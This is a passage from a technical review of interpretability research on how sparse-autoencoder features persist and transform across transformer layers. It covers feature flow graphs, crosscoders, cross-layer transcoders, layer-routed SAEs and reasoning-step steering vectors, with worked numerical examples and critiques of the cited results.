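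Suppressing the larger set of features gave a better combined score than suppressing the original ten, and the result depended less on the strength of suppression. Suppressing features in all layers up to a chosen one also worked better than suppressing them in that layer alone. With stronger suppression, the best single layer was earlier in the model.

Promoting a topic had more mixed results. For four topics, including weddings and religion, steering at several layers usually strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent. In a small extra test on research methods, for which the settings were not properly tuned, steering worked best at layer 5, even though all the starting features were in layer 12 or later.

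The results show that features from other layers are useful for steering, but the results are weaker evidence that one feature produces the next. The researchers kept only related features whose descriptions fitted the theme. Physics features found by searching Neuronpedia might have worked just as well, and comparing the two sets would show how much the flow graph adds.

In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) find links between features by intervention instead. They study cases where a model answers from memory even though the prompt gives a different answer. They amplify one candidate feature at a time and record the five features whose activations rise most in that layer and in each later layer. For steering, they favour features that many other candidates activate.

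In Gemma-2-9B, this left only eight features, and steering with all of them worked better than steering with any one. With all eight, the model gave the answer from the text 79% of the time on one dataset and 76% on another. An earlier method that steers with many more features, chosen by correlation, reached 70% and 43%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage on the first dataset was only two percentage points.

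Zhang and colleagues also compared the directions of features in other layers with that of a layer 28 feature that was particularly effective for steering. The most similar features were in neighbouring layers, and both similarity and steering effect tended to fall with distance. Adding the layer 28 direction to earlier layers steered the model about as well as adding it at layer 28, so the close matches probably steer well because they add almost the same vector. Some features further back had less similar directions but still activated the layer 28 feature, apparently through more complex computation, and cosine similarity alone could easily miss them.

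### How two weak matches can switch on a feature

A feature can depend on two earlier ones without closely resembling either. Suppose a target feature reads and writes along the direction $(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$ and fires if its score is above 6. The residual stream already contains a feature along $(1, 0, 0)$, and the MLP adds one along $(0, 1, 0)$, each with an activation of 6. Attention and some smaller features supply 3 along the third axis.

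| Active features | State of the stream | Target's score | Does the target fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream feature only | (6, 0, 3) | 5 | No |
| MLP feature only | (0, 6, 3) | 5 | No |
| Both | (6, 6, 3) | 9 | Yes |

The target has a cosine similarity of 0.67 to each of the two features. With a cutoff of 0.7, its origin would count as unexplained, even though deleting either feature switches the target off. The Estonia feature that Balcells and colleagues found in GPT-2 may work like this, since two features in the previous layer are almost always active when it is.

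The more sources a feature combines, the less it may resemble any one of them. If $n$ sources at right angles to each other contribute equally to a feature's direction, each has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ to it, which is 0.71 for two sources, 0.58 for three and 0.38 for seven. If abstract features combine more sources than token-bound ones, flow graphs based on similarity will tend to miss the connections to abstract features first.

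### Testing triples of features

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues test how many causal links cosine similarity misses. They mainly use Pythia-160M, a model with 12 layers, and look for *triples* of features:

- a *state feature* $s$ in the residual stream after layer 7
- an *update feature* $u$ in the MLP output of layer 8
- a *target feature* $t$ in the residual stream after layer 8

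They trained a top-k SAE with 33,024 features at each place, which gives about 36 trillion possible triples. To narrow these down, they ran the model on 20 million tokens and encoded the stream after layer 8 with and without the MLP's output. They kept triples in which the state and update features were strongly active and the MLP changed the target feature a lot.

They then ranked the triples by an *interaction score*. If $z_t$ is the target's activation and $E[z_t \mid s, u]$ is its average on tokens where both other features are active, the score is

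$$\frac{E[z_t \mid s, u] - E[z_t \mid s] - E[z_t \mid u] + E[z_t]}{\text{std}(z_t)}.$$

In the example above, suppose the stream and MLP features are each active on a tenth of tokens, independently of each other. The four averages are then 9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.09, and the standard deviation is about 0.9, so the score is about 8. If the target's activation were instead 9 whenever the MLP feature fired and 0 otherwise, the averages would be 9, 0.9, 9 and 0.9, and the score would be 0.

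The interaction score is still a statistical association. To test for a cause, Droste and colleagues delete the update feature from the MLP output on tokens where both $s$ and $u$ are active. If $\tilde z_t$ is the target's activation after the deletion, the *ablation score* is

$$A = \frac{E[z_t \mid s, u] - E[\tilde z_t \mid s, u]}{\text{std}(z_t)}.$$

A transition counts as strong if $A$ is at least 2 or at most −2. In the example, the target falls from 9 to 0, so $A$ is about 10.

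They repeated the test between layers 21 and 22 of Gemma-3-4B, but only on the triples with the highest rank:

| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by deletion | All | Top 30,000 |
| Strong transitions | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong, with both similarities below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong, with both similarities below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

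The similarities here compare the target with the state feature and with the update feature. For most strong transitions in Pythia, neither feature closely matches the target.

If a feature closely resembles an MLP feature, the link between them is probably causal. Of the 3,211 Pythia triples in which the update and target features had a similarity of at least 0.7, 70.2% were strong transitions, compared with about 14% of the rest. But these close matches made up only 6% of all strong transitions, so the MLP may still have caused a feature that resembles none of its own.

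This fits the deletion tests of Laptev and colleagues, who measured how often a matching feature is a cause, while Droste and colleagues measured how many of the causes had a match. Cosine similarity did better in Gemma, where the 30,000 triples with the most similar update and target features included 68% of the strong transitions. Selecting triples by the similarity of their state and target features captured only 14%.

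### What counts as a strong transition

The 88% figure is a share of triples, so it doesn't mean that 88% of features have causes that cosine similarity can't find. The same pair of update and target features can appear in many triples with different state features, so a pair that fires in many contexts could have a large influence on the figure.

A transition can also count as strong even if the target stays active. SAE features are inactive on most tokens, so their standard deviation over all tokens is small compared with their activation when they fire. If the ablation score uses that standard deviation, as its formula implies, a fall from 9 to 7.2 in the example would count as strong, even though the target would still be clearly active.

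The count also includes transitions in which the update feature suppresses the target. Deleting such a feature raises the target's activation and makes $A$ negative. We wouldn't expect a feature to point in the same direction as the one it suppresses, so these cases are weak evidence about whether similarity can find a feature's origin. Separate percentages for positive and negative scores would show how much these cases matter.

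The deletion test also doesn't prove that the two earlier features act jointly. Droste and colleagues deleted only the update feature, so the test shows that it affects the target while the state feature is active, but not that the state feature is needed. In a smaller experiment, they deleted state features and measured the effect on the update features instead of the target. The effect was strong in 92% of 4,096 highly ranked pairs. The state feature may therefore often act through the MLP, by causing the update feature to fire, rather than by combining with it.

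One could separate these possibilities by deleting the state feature only after the MLP has run as usual. If the target needs both features directly, as in the example, it should switch off. If the state feature matters only because it activates the update feature, the target should keep firing.

### Why similar directions can have different effects

A more basic limitation of comparing decoder directions is that their cosine similarity reflects only what the two features write. Liu and Deng treat a feature as its encoder and decoder vectors together. An earlier feature causes a later one to fire through what the earlier decoder writes and the later encoder reads, so comparing decoders leaves out the later encoder.

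Suppose a target feature has decoder direction $(1, 0)$ but encoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. An MLP feature with decoder direction $(0, 1)$ has a cosine similarity of 0 to the target's decoder direction, but it raises the target's score by 0.8 for every unit of activation. Comparing the MLP feature's decoder with the target's encoder would find this link. The problem should be smaller in the Gemma 2 SAEs, where a feature's encoder and decoder directions are similar.

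A near-perfect match can also be inactive. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy model whose true features were known. In a good SAE, all 22 features that the toy model represented well had a match with a similarity of at least 0.9. But two of those matches, both with a similarity above 0.999, never fired when the true feature was present. They pointed in the opposite direction, which Bal's measure counts as a match. Laptev and colleagues do not count opposite directions, so flow graphs should avoid this error.

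Bal also found that similarity predicted causal effects better in the good SAE than in a poor one. The correlation between similarity and how specifically a deletion affected the intended feature was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one. Flow graphs may therefore be less reliable at layers with poorer SAEs.

Features that fire on similar texts and promote similar words can still have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two such features for "green". When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The second mainly feeds later features for colour codes. When they asked for the hex code of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

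Anthropic then tested whether knowing which later features a feature feeds helps predict its effect. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked groups of three to five similar features by how likely each was to change an answer. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each feature, and 0.381 when also given the later features. The test used only ten groups, so this is modest evidence that a feature's connections provide information missing from its description.

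### From two layer pairs to whole models

So far, the evidence that cosine similarity misses most causes comes from one pair of neighbouring layers in a small model, Pythia-160M, which has ten other such pairs. Droste and colleagues also trained their SAEs with only one random seed. The Gemma test covers one pair of layers at about 65% of the model's depth, and the top-ranked triples may differ from the rest. The lower share of misses in the Gemma test could come from the model, the layer, the SAEs or the selection of triples.

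Both tests also cover only what the MLP adds. A feature that depends on a whole passage may have several causes at other positions, which act through attention. Neither decoder similarity nor these triples would reveal them.

A better test would be to run both methods on every layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has public SAEs for the residual stream and the MLP outputs. One could then measure whether the target features that cosine similarity misses are more nonlocal than the ones it explains. If the missed targets depend on more context, a set of flow graphs would make the model look more tied to the current token than it is.

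## Can one dictionary describe all layers at once?

Researchers can train one dictionary on several layers instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards. Each feature then has the same index at every depth, but the training method determines what counts as the same feature. Some methods fix a feature's direction and let it fire in any layer, while others fix when it fires and let its direction change between layers. The two approaches give different estimates of how many layers a feature lasts.

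### One direction for every layer

The simplest method pools the states from all layers as if they came from one layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a top-k SAE this way on each of several models, mainly from the Pythia family. A token in a 24-layer model gives the SAE 24 separate training examples. Each feature has one encoder direction and one decoder direction for the whole model, so the SAE can identify it as the same feature across layers only if its direction stays the same. Yun and colleagues also assumed fixed directions in their dictionary for BERT.

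Because layers only add to the residual stream, Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, they looked at how a feature's activation is spread over the layers. If $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of feature $j$ on token $t$ in layer $\ell$, the share of that layer is

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}.$$

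The variance of the layer number $L$ under this distribution is zero if the feature is active in only one layer. It grows as the activation spreads to more distant layers. Lawson and colleagues computed it for one feature on one token, for one feature over all tokens, and for all features together, and then formed two ratios:

$$\frac{E[\text{Var}(L \mid j)]}{\text{Var}(L)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{E[\text{Var}(L \mid j, t)]}{E[\text{Var}(L \mid j)]}.$$

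The first ratio is high if a typical feature is active at many depths over a large body of text. The second is high if the feature is also active at many depths on a single token. Suppose a feature fires equally strongly on two tokens, but only in layer 2 on one and only in layer 10 on the other. The variance of its layer number is 16 over both tokens together but 0 on each token, so the second ratio is 0. If the feature fired in both layers on both tokens, the ratio would be 1.

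Across 10 million tokens, the first ratio was between 54 and 88%, depending on the model, and the second was about 1 to 10%. The same direction is therefore active at many depths across tokens, but only in a narrow range of layers on any one token. On an example prompt, many features were active in just one layer.

A low second ratio rules out features that last for most of the model, but not features that last for several layers. In a 24-layer model, a feature that stays on for five neighbouring layers on a given token has a variance of 2 on that token. If its variance over all tokens is 40, which is close to an even spread over the whole model, the ratio is only 5%.

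Lawson and colleagues blame representational drift between layers for limiting how many layers a feature stays active in. To test this, they used the tuned lens to bring the layers' coordinates closer together. If drift were the only obstacle, features should then have stayed active in more layers. On single tokens, activations did spread over somewhat more layers. But the first ratio fell to between 37 and 41%, so over the whole corpus each feature covered a narrower range of depths than before.

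Both changes make some sense if a fixed direction can represent different things in different layers. Putting the layers in similar coordinates would let a feature persist through more layers and stop unrelated features from sharing a direction. The translation is only partial, however, because the tuned lens may not align information that the final prediction doesn't use.

The dictionary could also have learned several copies of a feature, one for each range of layers. Lawson and colleagues looked for pairs of features with very similar directions and found few. But if a feature's direction changed enough across layers to need a new copy, the copies would not have very similar directions, so this result doesn't rule them out.

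### One activation, many directions

Lawson and colleagues first tried joining the states from all layers into one long vector. They gave this up because each feature would then have a single activation for the whole model, so they couldn't plot how it varied with depth. They also doubted that one set of features should describe both early states, which mostly hold the current token, and later states, which hold more information about the context.

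A *crosscoder* does use a single activation. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, gave each feature a separate encoder and decoder vector for every layer. If $a^\ell(x)$ is the state at layer $\ell$, the crosscoder computes

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{enc}\,a^\ell(x) + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\ell(x) = W^\ell_{dec}\,f(x) + b^\ell_{dec}.$$

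The encoder adds up evidence from all layers into one activation per feature, and the decoder uses that activation to reconstruct every layer. Directions in different layers belong to the same feature if they appear on the same tokens, even if they point different ways.

Suppose the model represents a concept along $(1, 0)$ in layer 1 and along $(0, 1)$ in layer 2, with a strength of 3 in both. A multi-layer SAE needs two features to represent the concept, but a crosscoder needs only one, with a single activation of 3 and a different decoder direction for each layer.

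Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|a^\ell(x) - \hat a^\ell(x)\|^2 + \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_\ell \|W^\ell_{dec,i}\|,$$

where $\|W^\ell_{dec,i}\|$ is the length of feature $i$'s decoder vector at layer $\ell$. Each layer that a feature writes to adds to its cost, so the decoder vector should be short wherever the feature doesn't help much. The lengths, or *decoder norms*, therefore give a profile of the feature over depth. A feature with norms of 0.2, 1 and 0.5 in layers 3, 4 and 5 peaks at layer 4.

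Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which suggests that the separate SAEs were learning many of the same features. The crosscoder was also far better at describing the whole model with few active features, because a feature that persists through ten layers counts once in a crosscoder but ten times in separate SAEs.

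The drawback is that crosscoders take a lot of computation to train. A crosscoder with 100,000 features for 18 layers needs about as much as 18 SAEs with 100,000 features each, or 1.8 million features in total. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers reduced the computation, but the loss rose steadily as the window shrank, and no width stood out as a good compromise.

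In a random sample of 50 features, most had a decoder norm that peaked in one layer and declined in the layers before and after it. Some declined abruptly, but more often the change was gradual, and many features kept a substantial norm in most or all layers. Features therefore span more layers than the multi-layer SAE results suggest, as we would expect if features persist while their directions change.

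The decoder directions were much more similar from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they changed a lot even where the norm stayed high. Lindsey and colleagues call this *feature drift*. Some features kept a nearly constant direction across the layers where they were present, but one that persisted through the whole model changed direction quickly. Residual connections alone would carry a feature forward unchanged, so the layers in between must be changing the direction of the features that drift.

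A smaller experiment suggests why a feature's direction can change from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output, with encoders that read only the stream. The features fell into three clear groups: those found only in the stream, those found only in the MLP's output, and those found in both. For features found in both, the two directions had a weak positive relation on average. The MLP seems to write many existing features again along a different direction. For example, if a feature has length 4 along one axis and the MLP adds 2 at right angles to it, the feature's direction in the stream turns by about 27 degrees.

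The features found only in the MLP's output were often more abstract than the features that activated them. One fires on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", while each of its strongest inputs fires on one of these words in certain contexts. Steps like this could make features more abstract with depth, but the observation is anecdotal, and Lindsey and colleagues don't report how many such steps occur at each layer.

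A more basic limitation for studying abstraction is that a crosscoder feature has only one activation on each token, so what makes it fire can't change with depth. When a general feature narrows in a later layer, as the "evidence" feature in GPT-2 seems to, a crosscoder has to use two features, and researchers still have to link the two. A crosscoder's depth profiles describe how a feature's output side changes across layers while its input side stays fixed.

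A shared dictionary may also describe some depths better than others. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tests a crosscoder on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. It replaces states with their reconstructions and measures how much of the model's performance remains. A score of 1 means all of it remains, and 0 means the model does no better than with the MLP zeroed. The score was above 0.9 for the first layer and 0.13 for the last. The dictionary may have been too small, since it had 1,536 features for 17 places in the model.

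### Writing to eight layers while reading from two

A crosscoder feature can write to a layer without reading from it, and you can't tell this from the decoder norms. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) therefore measured which layers a feature depends on. They trained crosscoders on eight neighbouring layers in the middle of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B.

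Their first measure, *norm coherence*, is the sum of a feature's decoder norms divided by the largest one. It is 1 if the feature writes to a single layer and 8 if it writes equally to all eight. For the second measure, they set the crosscoder's input from one layer to zero and see how the feature's activation changes. If $z$ is the activation with all layers and $z_\ell$ the activation without layer $\ell$, then

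$$S_\ell = E\left[\frac{|z - z_\ell|}{z}\right], \qquad \text{functional coherence} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell}.$$

(The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator of $S_\ell$ to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 and equal decoder norms in all eight layers. Removing layer 12 lowers the activation to 0, removing layer 13 lowers it to 5, and removing any of the other six lowers it to 9.5. The values of $S_\ell$ are then 1, 0.5 and six times 0.05, which add up to 1.8. Dividing this sum by the largest value, 1, gives a functional coherence of 1.8, even though the norm coherence is 8.

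Real crosscoders look much like this example. In Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7, while the average functional coherence was about 2. Similar decoder norms across layers are therefore poor evidence that a feature draws on many layers.

Demou and colleagues consider this a failure of the crosscoder, but it could be harmless. Neighbouring layers hold much of the same information, so an encoder may need to read a feature from only one or two of them, even if the feature is present in all eight. Functional coherence describes how the crosscoder detects a feature, but the model may use that feature in more or fewer layers. The training objective may also partly explain the even decoder norms because, unlike the one Lindsey and colleagues used, it doesn't penalize writing to extra layers.

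To get features that depend on more layers, Demou and colleagues made two changes. In a standard crosscoder, a feature's vectors in different layers are free to take any values. An *fmxcoder* (short for factorized masked crosscoder) builds all of them from a shared set of components, each of which combines a direction $w_r$ with a pattern of strengths $V_{\ell r}$ over the layers. In the simplest version, the vector of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

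$$\sum_r U_{ir}\,V_{\ell r}\,w_r,$$

where $U_{ir}$ is the weight of component $r$ in that feature. Suppose one component has strengths 1, 0.5 and 0 in three layers, and another has 0, 0.5 and 1. A feature that uses both equally points along the first direction in the first layer, halfway between the two in the second, and along the second direction in the third. Factorised weights can thus represent gradual drift. The main experiments use a more flexible version, in which the same layer pattern can act differently for different features.

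The other change is *layer masking*. For each training token, each of the eight layers has a 5% chance of being hidden from the crosscoder, which still has to reconstruct all eight. About a third of tokens have at least one layer hidden. A feature that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is hidden, so training favours features that can use several.

In Pythia-410M, the two changes together roughly doubled functional coherence, while neither had much effect alone. Demou and colleagues also tested how well the best single feature could do each of six classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news article. These are the average F1 scores:

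| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised, no masking | Factorised, with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Factorised dictionaries did best in every model and also had 25 to 50% less reconstruction error than standard crosscoders. But masking lowered the classification scores. At least in Pythia-410M, the features of the best-performing dictionaries depend on no more layers than those of a standard crosscoder, so the improvement must come from something else, probably the shared components.

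Features that depend on many layers seem more conceptual. In Gemma 2 2B, features for US states and cities, words with negative feelings, and verbs of advocacy all had a functional coherence of about 7, while features for digits, closing brackets and fragments of words scored 1. These examples come from the two ends of the scale, so they don't show how strong the relationship is among ordinary features.

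A larger comparison used GPT-4o mini to label features from their most strongly activating tokens, classing a feature as semantic if it fires on tokens with a shared meaning. Each standard crosscoder had between 128 and 405 semantic features, while each masked fmxcoder had between 1,195 and 3,319. In Gemma 2 2B, the semantic share of all features labelled either semantic or surface-level was 6% with the standard crosscoder and 44% with the masked fmxcoder. Pythia-1.4B showed a smaller increase, from 4% to 12%.

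This comparison doesn't separate the two changes, because it leaves out the factorised dictionary without masking. Depending on many layers also may not make a feature abstract. A digit is easy to recognise from any one layer, while evidence for a concept may be weaker in each layer, so combining several layers would help. A direct test would correlate functional coherence with an independent measure of abstraction across all features in one dictionary.

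### Features that write to later layers

Crosscoders that read all layers at once can't represent the order of events, since a late layer can help switch on a feature that then appears in an early one. A *cross-layer transcoder* respects the order. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $f^k$ contains the activations of the features that read layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

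$$\hat m_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} f^k + b_\ell.$$

Lindsey and colleagues proposed this design because several MLPs may build or strengthen the same feature. In their example, two features combine into a third over two layers, and all three then persist. Separate SAEs would need 13 features to describe this across five layers, and many of the causal links between them would only connect a feature to a copy of itself in another layer. One dictionary with the right structure would need only three features.

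A cross-layer transcoder's simpler description of a model can be wrong about causes. Suppose a feature for "France" in layer 5 makes the MLP in layer 7 write "Europe", which makes the MLP in layer 9 write "euro". The transcoder can let the "France" feature write "euro" at layer 9 directly. Its predictions are right on ordinary text, but if someone deletes "Europe" at layer 7, the model no longer produces "euro" at layer 9, while the transcoder still predicts it. Lindsey and colleagues warned that the transcoder's causal account would probably differ from the model's actual computation.

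Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how much features write to later layers in two open cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. If $d_k$ is a feature's decoder vector for layer $k$ and the feature reads layer $\ell$, the share that goes to later layers is

$$\frac{\sum_{k > \ell} \|d_k\|^2}{\sum_{k \ge \ell} \|d_k\|^2}.$$

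The share was generally above 0.8 for features that don't resemble any single neuron of the MLP at the layer they read. Late layers also had a distinct group of features that closely match a neuron, and their share was around 0.5.

A share above 0.8 is less striking given how many later layers most features can write to. A feature at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B that wrote equally to all 26 layers would have a share of 0.96. At layer 18, with seven layers left, an equal-writing feature would have a share of 0.88. The measurements show that cross-layer writing is common, but we would need to compare them with these values to tell whether features write disproportionately to later layers.

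The closer a feature was to a neuron, the less it wrote to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. In ordinary transcoders, which cover one layer each, the features closest to neurons were the best at reproducing how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. They were also more likely to reappear with a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore suspect that cross-layer connections are not faithful to the model. They call this evidence preliminary, and they didn't test their suspicion by intervening on the cross-layer features.

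In ordinary transcoders, features that match neurons are also much more common in later layers. In Gemma 3 4B, they account for almost none of the feature activations in early layers but more than half in late ones. Some of these late features may be copies of the prediction and suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found at similar depths.

### Choosing one layer for each token

A dictionary can also cover several layers by reading only one of them on each token. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a small *router* to a top-k SAE to make RouteSAE. The router adds up a token's states from several layers, multiplies the sum by a learned matrix to get one score per layer, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The SAE then reconstructs the state from the layer with the highest probability, scaled by that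 probability. Like a multi-layer SAE, RouteSAE uses one direction per feature for all layers.

Shi and colleagues trained their routed SAE on layers 3 to 11 of the 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It found more than 4,000 interpretable features, compared with just over 3,000 for a top-k SAE trained on layer 11. Their examples fit the usual account of depth. Features for units of weight and the Olympics came from shallow layers, and a feature for the pattern "more X than Y" came from deeper ones. But a version that chose layers at random sometimes found even more features, so the router's choices may not explain the gain.

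RouteSAE lost its lead when *ScopeSAE* repeated the comparison, with 2,784 interpretable features to the single-layer SAE's 2,916. The router had picked layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens, which made RouteSAE almost a single-layer SAE. Training rewards the router for low reconstruction error, so it can settle on whichever layer is easiest to reconstruct.

*ScopeSAE* chooses the layer by its effect on the prediction instead. For each token, it computes

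$$s_\ell = \nabla_{h_\ell} \log p(\text{next token}) \cdot h_\ell,$$

which estimates how much the log-probability of the next token would fall if the state $h_\ell$ were set to zero. It puts the scores for layers 3 to 11 on a common scale and trains on the state with the highest one. This spreads the choices much more evenly, with 8 to 18% of tokens for each layer.

If shallow layers held words and deeper ones held meanings, features for words should mostly come from shallow layers and features for concepts from deep ones. GPT-4o sorted 100 features into four types, and the chosen layers for their strongest activations were:

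| Type of feature | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word and its variants | 55.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
| A concept across different words | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
| A role in the context, such as contrast | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Punctuation, syntax or noise | 25.5% | 34.4% | 40.1% |

Features for concepts and contextual roles come mostly from the shallowest third of the range, while features for punctuation and syntax tend to come from the deepest third. This is nearly the opposite of the usual account. For example, a feature for comparisons, which fires on words such as "than" and "compared", came from layer 3 in all 64 of its examples, but Shi and colleagues used "more X than Y" as an example of a deep feature.

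According to *ScopeSAE*, the two accounts differ because the usual one describes what a layer tends to represent on average, while the table shows which layer's state matters most to one particular prediction. The state at layer 3 might matter a great deal because many later layers build on it, even if the concept becomes explicit only later.

But the feature was still active on the state from layer 3, so that state must already contain something that distinguishes comparisons from other text. It could be as simple as the presence of "than" or "compared", since either word identifies a comparison without much context. A feature that responds to both words would look conceptual to a judge.

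The percentages also depend on few features. When GPT-4o's labels were checked against human ones, GPT-4o had labeled only 6 of 100 features contextual. Since 87% of the features in the main analysis drew all their examples from a single layer, moving one or two contextual features from layer 3 to layer 9 could change the contextual row considerably. The table gives reason to doubt that, when a state is chosen for its effect on the output, its depth indicates how abstract its features are. It is weak evidence about the order in which a model forms its concepts.

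### Modelling only what is new

All of these dictionaries spend some of their capacity on information that a layer merely receives from earlier ones. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove that information before training. They take a few layers of a model and fit a linear map from each to the next, with a matrix $A$ and an offset $c$. They then train the later layer's SAE on the *residual*, the part of the state that the map fails to predict:

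$$r = h_{\text{later}} - (A\,h_{\text{earlier}} + c).$$

Suppose the earlier state is $(3, 1)$ and the map turns it by 90 degrees, which predicts $(-1, 3)$ for the later state. If the later state is actually $(-1, 5)$, the residual is $(0, 2)$, and the SAE has to describe only that residual. An ordinary SAE would have to describe all of $(-1, 5)$, including the part the model only rotated.

This assumes another kind of sameness, in which anything a linear map can predict from an earlier layer counts as old. A feature can change direction between layers, since the map can rotate it. Features don't have to keep the same index, because the aim is to avoid learning old ones again.

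Poduval and colleagues tested residualised SAEs on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. Depending on how many features could be active, these SAEs explained 78 to 86% of the original variance, compared with 82 to 90% for ordinary SAEs. But their directions overlapped less, and they preserved the model's predictions better when reconstructions from clean states replaced all four layers. With up to 320 active features per layer, the cross-entropy loss was 2.40, close to the original model's 2.26.

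In a more realistic test, where each replacement changed the input to the next, ordinary SAEs did better with 40 active features per layer, and residualised ones did better with 160 or 320. With few active features, the dictionary may describe the residual too poorly, and the error carries into later reconstructions.

Residualised SAEs could help locate where abstract features first appear, since a feature that a layer inherits should mostly drop out of that layer's dictionary. But linear prediction is an imperfect test of whether a feature is new. If a text about France usually leads a later layer to represent "Paris", the linear map can predict part of "Paris" from "France" and remove it, even though the later layer computed it. Conversely, a feature that the model carries forward nonlinearly would count as new.

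The spacing also makes it unclear where a feature first appears, since one that is new at layer 12 could have appeared anywhere from layer 7 to layer 12. With a residualised SAE for every layer, one could measure the nonlocality of only the new features at each layer. If their average nonlocality flattened halfway through the model, as it does for ordinary features, then later layers inheriting features from earlier ones could not be the only cause of the plateau.

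## At what depth do directions for reasoning steps and plans take effect?

Researchers often look in the middle layers for directions that represent a kind of reasoning step, such as backtracking, or something the model will write later. For example, *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) trains its SAEs on layer 13 of a 28-layer reasoning model, which it calls "a representative intermediate layer".

The depth profile makes the choice of middle layers plausible. Features there depend on a wide stretch of text, and a model probably needs that much context to recognise that its approach has failed. A plan also has to form before the last layer, because the state there affects only the next token. But neither argument shows that these directions are in the middle layers. The profile describes averages over thousands of features, and the few that represent steps or plans could be exceptions.

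### Vectors for backtracking and other steps

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues looked for directions for individual reasoning steps in three small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the long reasoning of its R1 model. The models worked on 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the parts of each solution by behaviour, such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing an example or adding knowledge.

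For each behaviour and each layer $\ell$, they computed a difference of means:

$$u_\ell = \text{mean of } h_\ell \text{ over labelled passages} \;-\; \text{mean of } h_\ell \text{ over all the text}.$$

A labelled passage covers up to ten tokens and includes the token just before the behaviour starts, where the change of course is presumably determined. Each vector was then scaled to the length of an average state in its layer.

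To rank the layers, they estimated how much adding $u_\ell$ just before a labelled passage would change the model's prediction of the next token. They approximated this change with a gradient, which is much faster than running the model again for every vector:

$$\text{effect} \approx u_\ell \cdot \nabla_{h_\ell} L,$$

where $L$ measures the change in the prediction. The effects peaked in the middle layers, and Venhoff and colleagues chose these layers for steering:

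| Behaviour | Llama-8B (32 layers) | Qwen-1.5B (28 layers) | Qwen-14B (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty | 12 (38%) | 18 (64%) | 29 (60%) |
| Testing an example | 12 (38%) | 15 (54%) | 29 (60%) |
| Backtracking | 12 (38%) | 17 (61%) | 29 (60%) |
| Adding knowledge | 12 (38%) | 18 (64%) | 24 (50%) |

In Llama-8B, all four behaviours have the same best layer. That layer may simply be sensitive to any added vector. Scoring random vectors of the same length would help to check this.

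The choice also depended on leaving out some early layers. The first layers of Llama-8B had high scores too, but their vectors closely resembled the embeddings of individual tokens. We would expect this from a difference of means. If "Wait" makes up 8% of the tokens in backtracking passages and 0.5% of all tokens, an early vector contains about 0.075 times the embedding of "Wait", while words that are equally common in both cancel out. Adding such a vector could affect the model much as reading "Wait" does.

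Qwen-14B showed no such pattern, so Venhoff and colleagues could choose from more of its layers. But its early vectors could still represent words, because a comparison with embeddings can miss a word whose representation has drifted.

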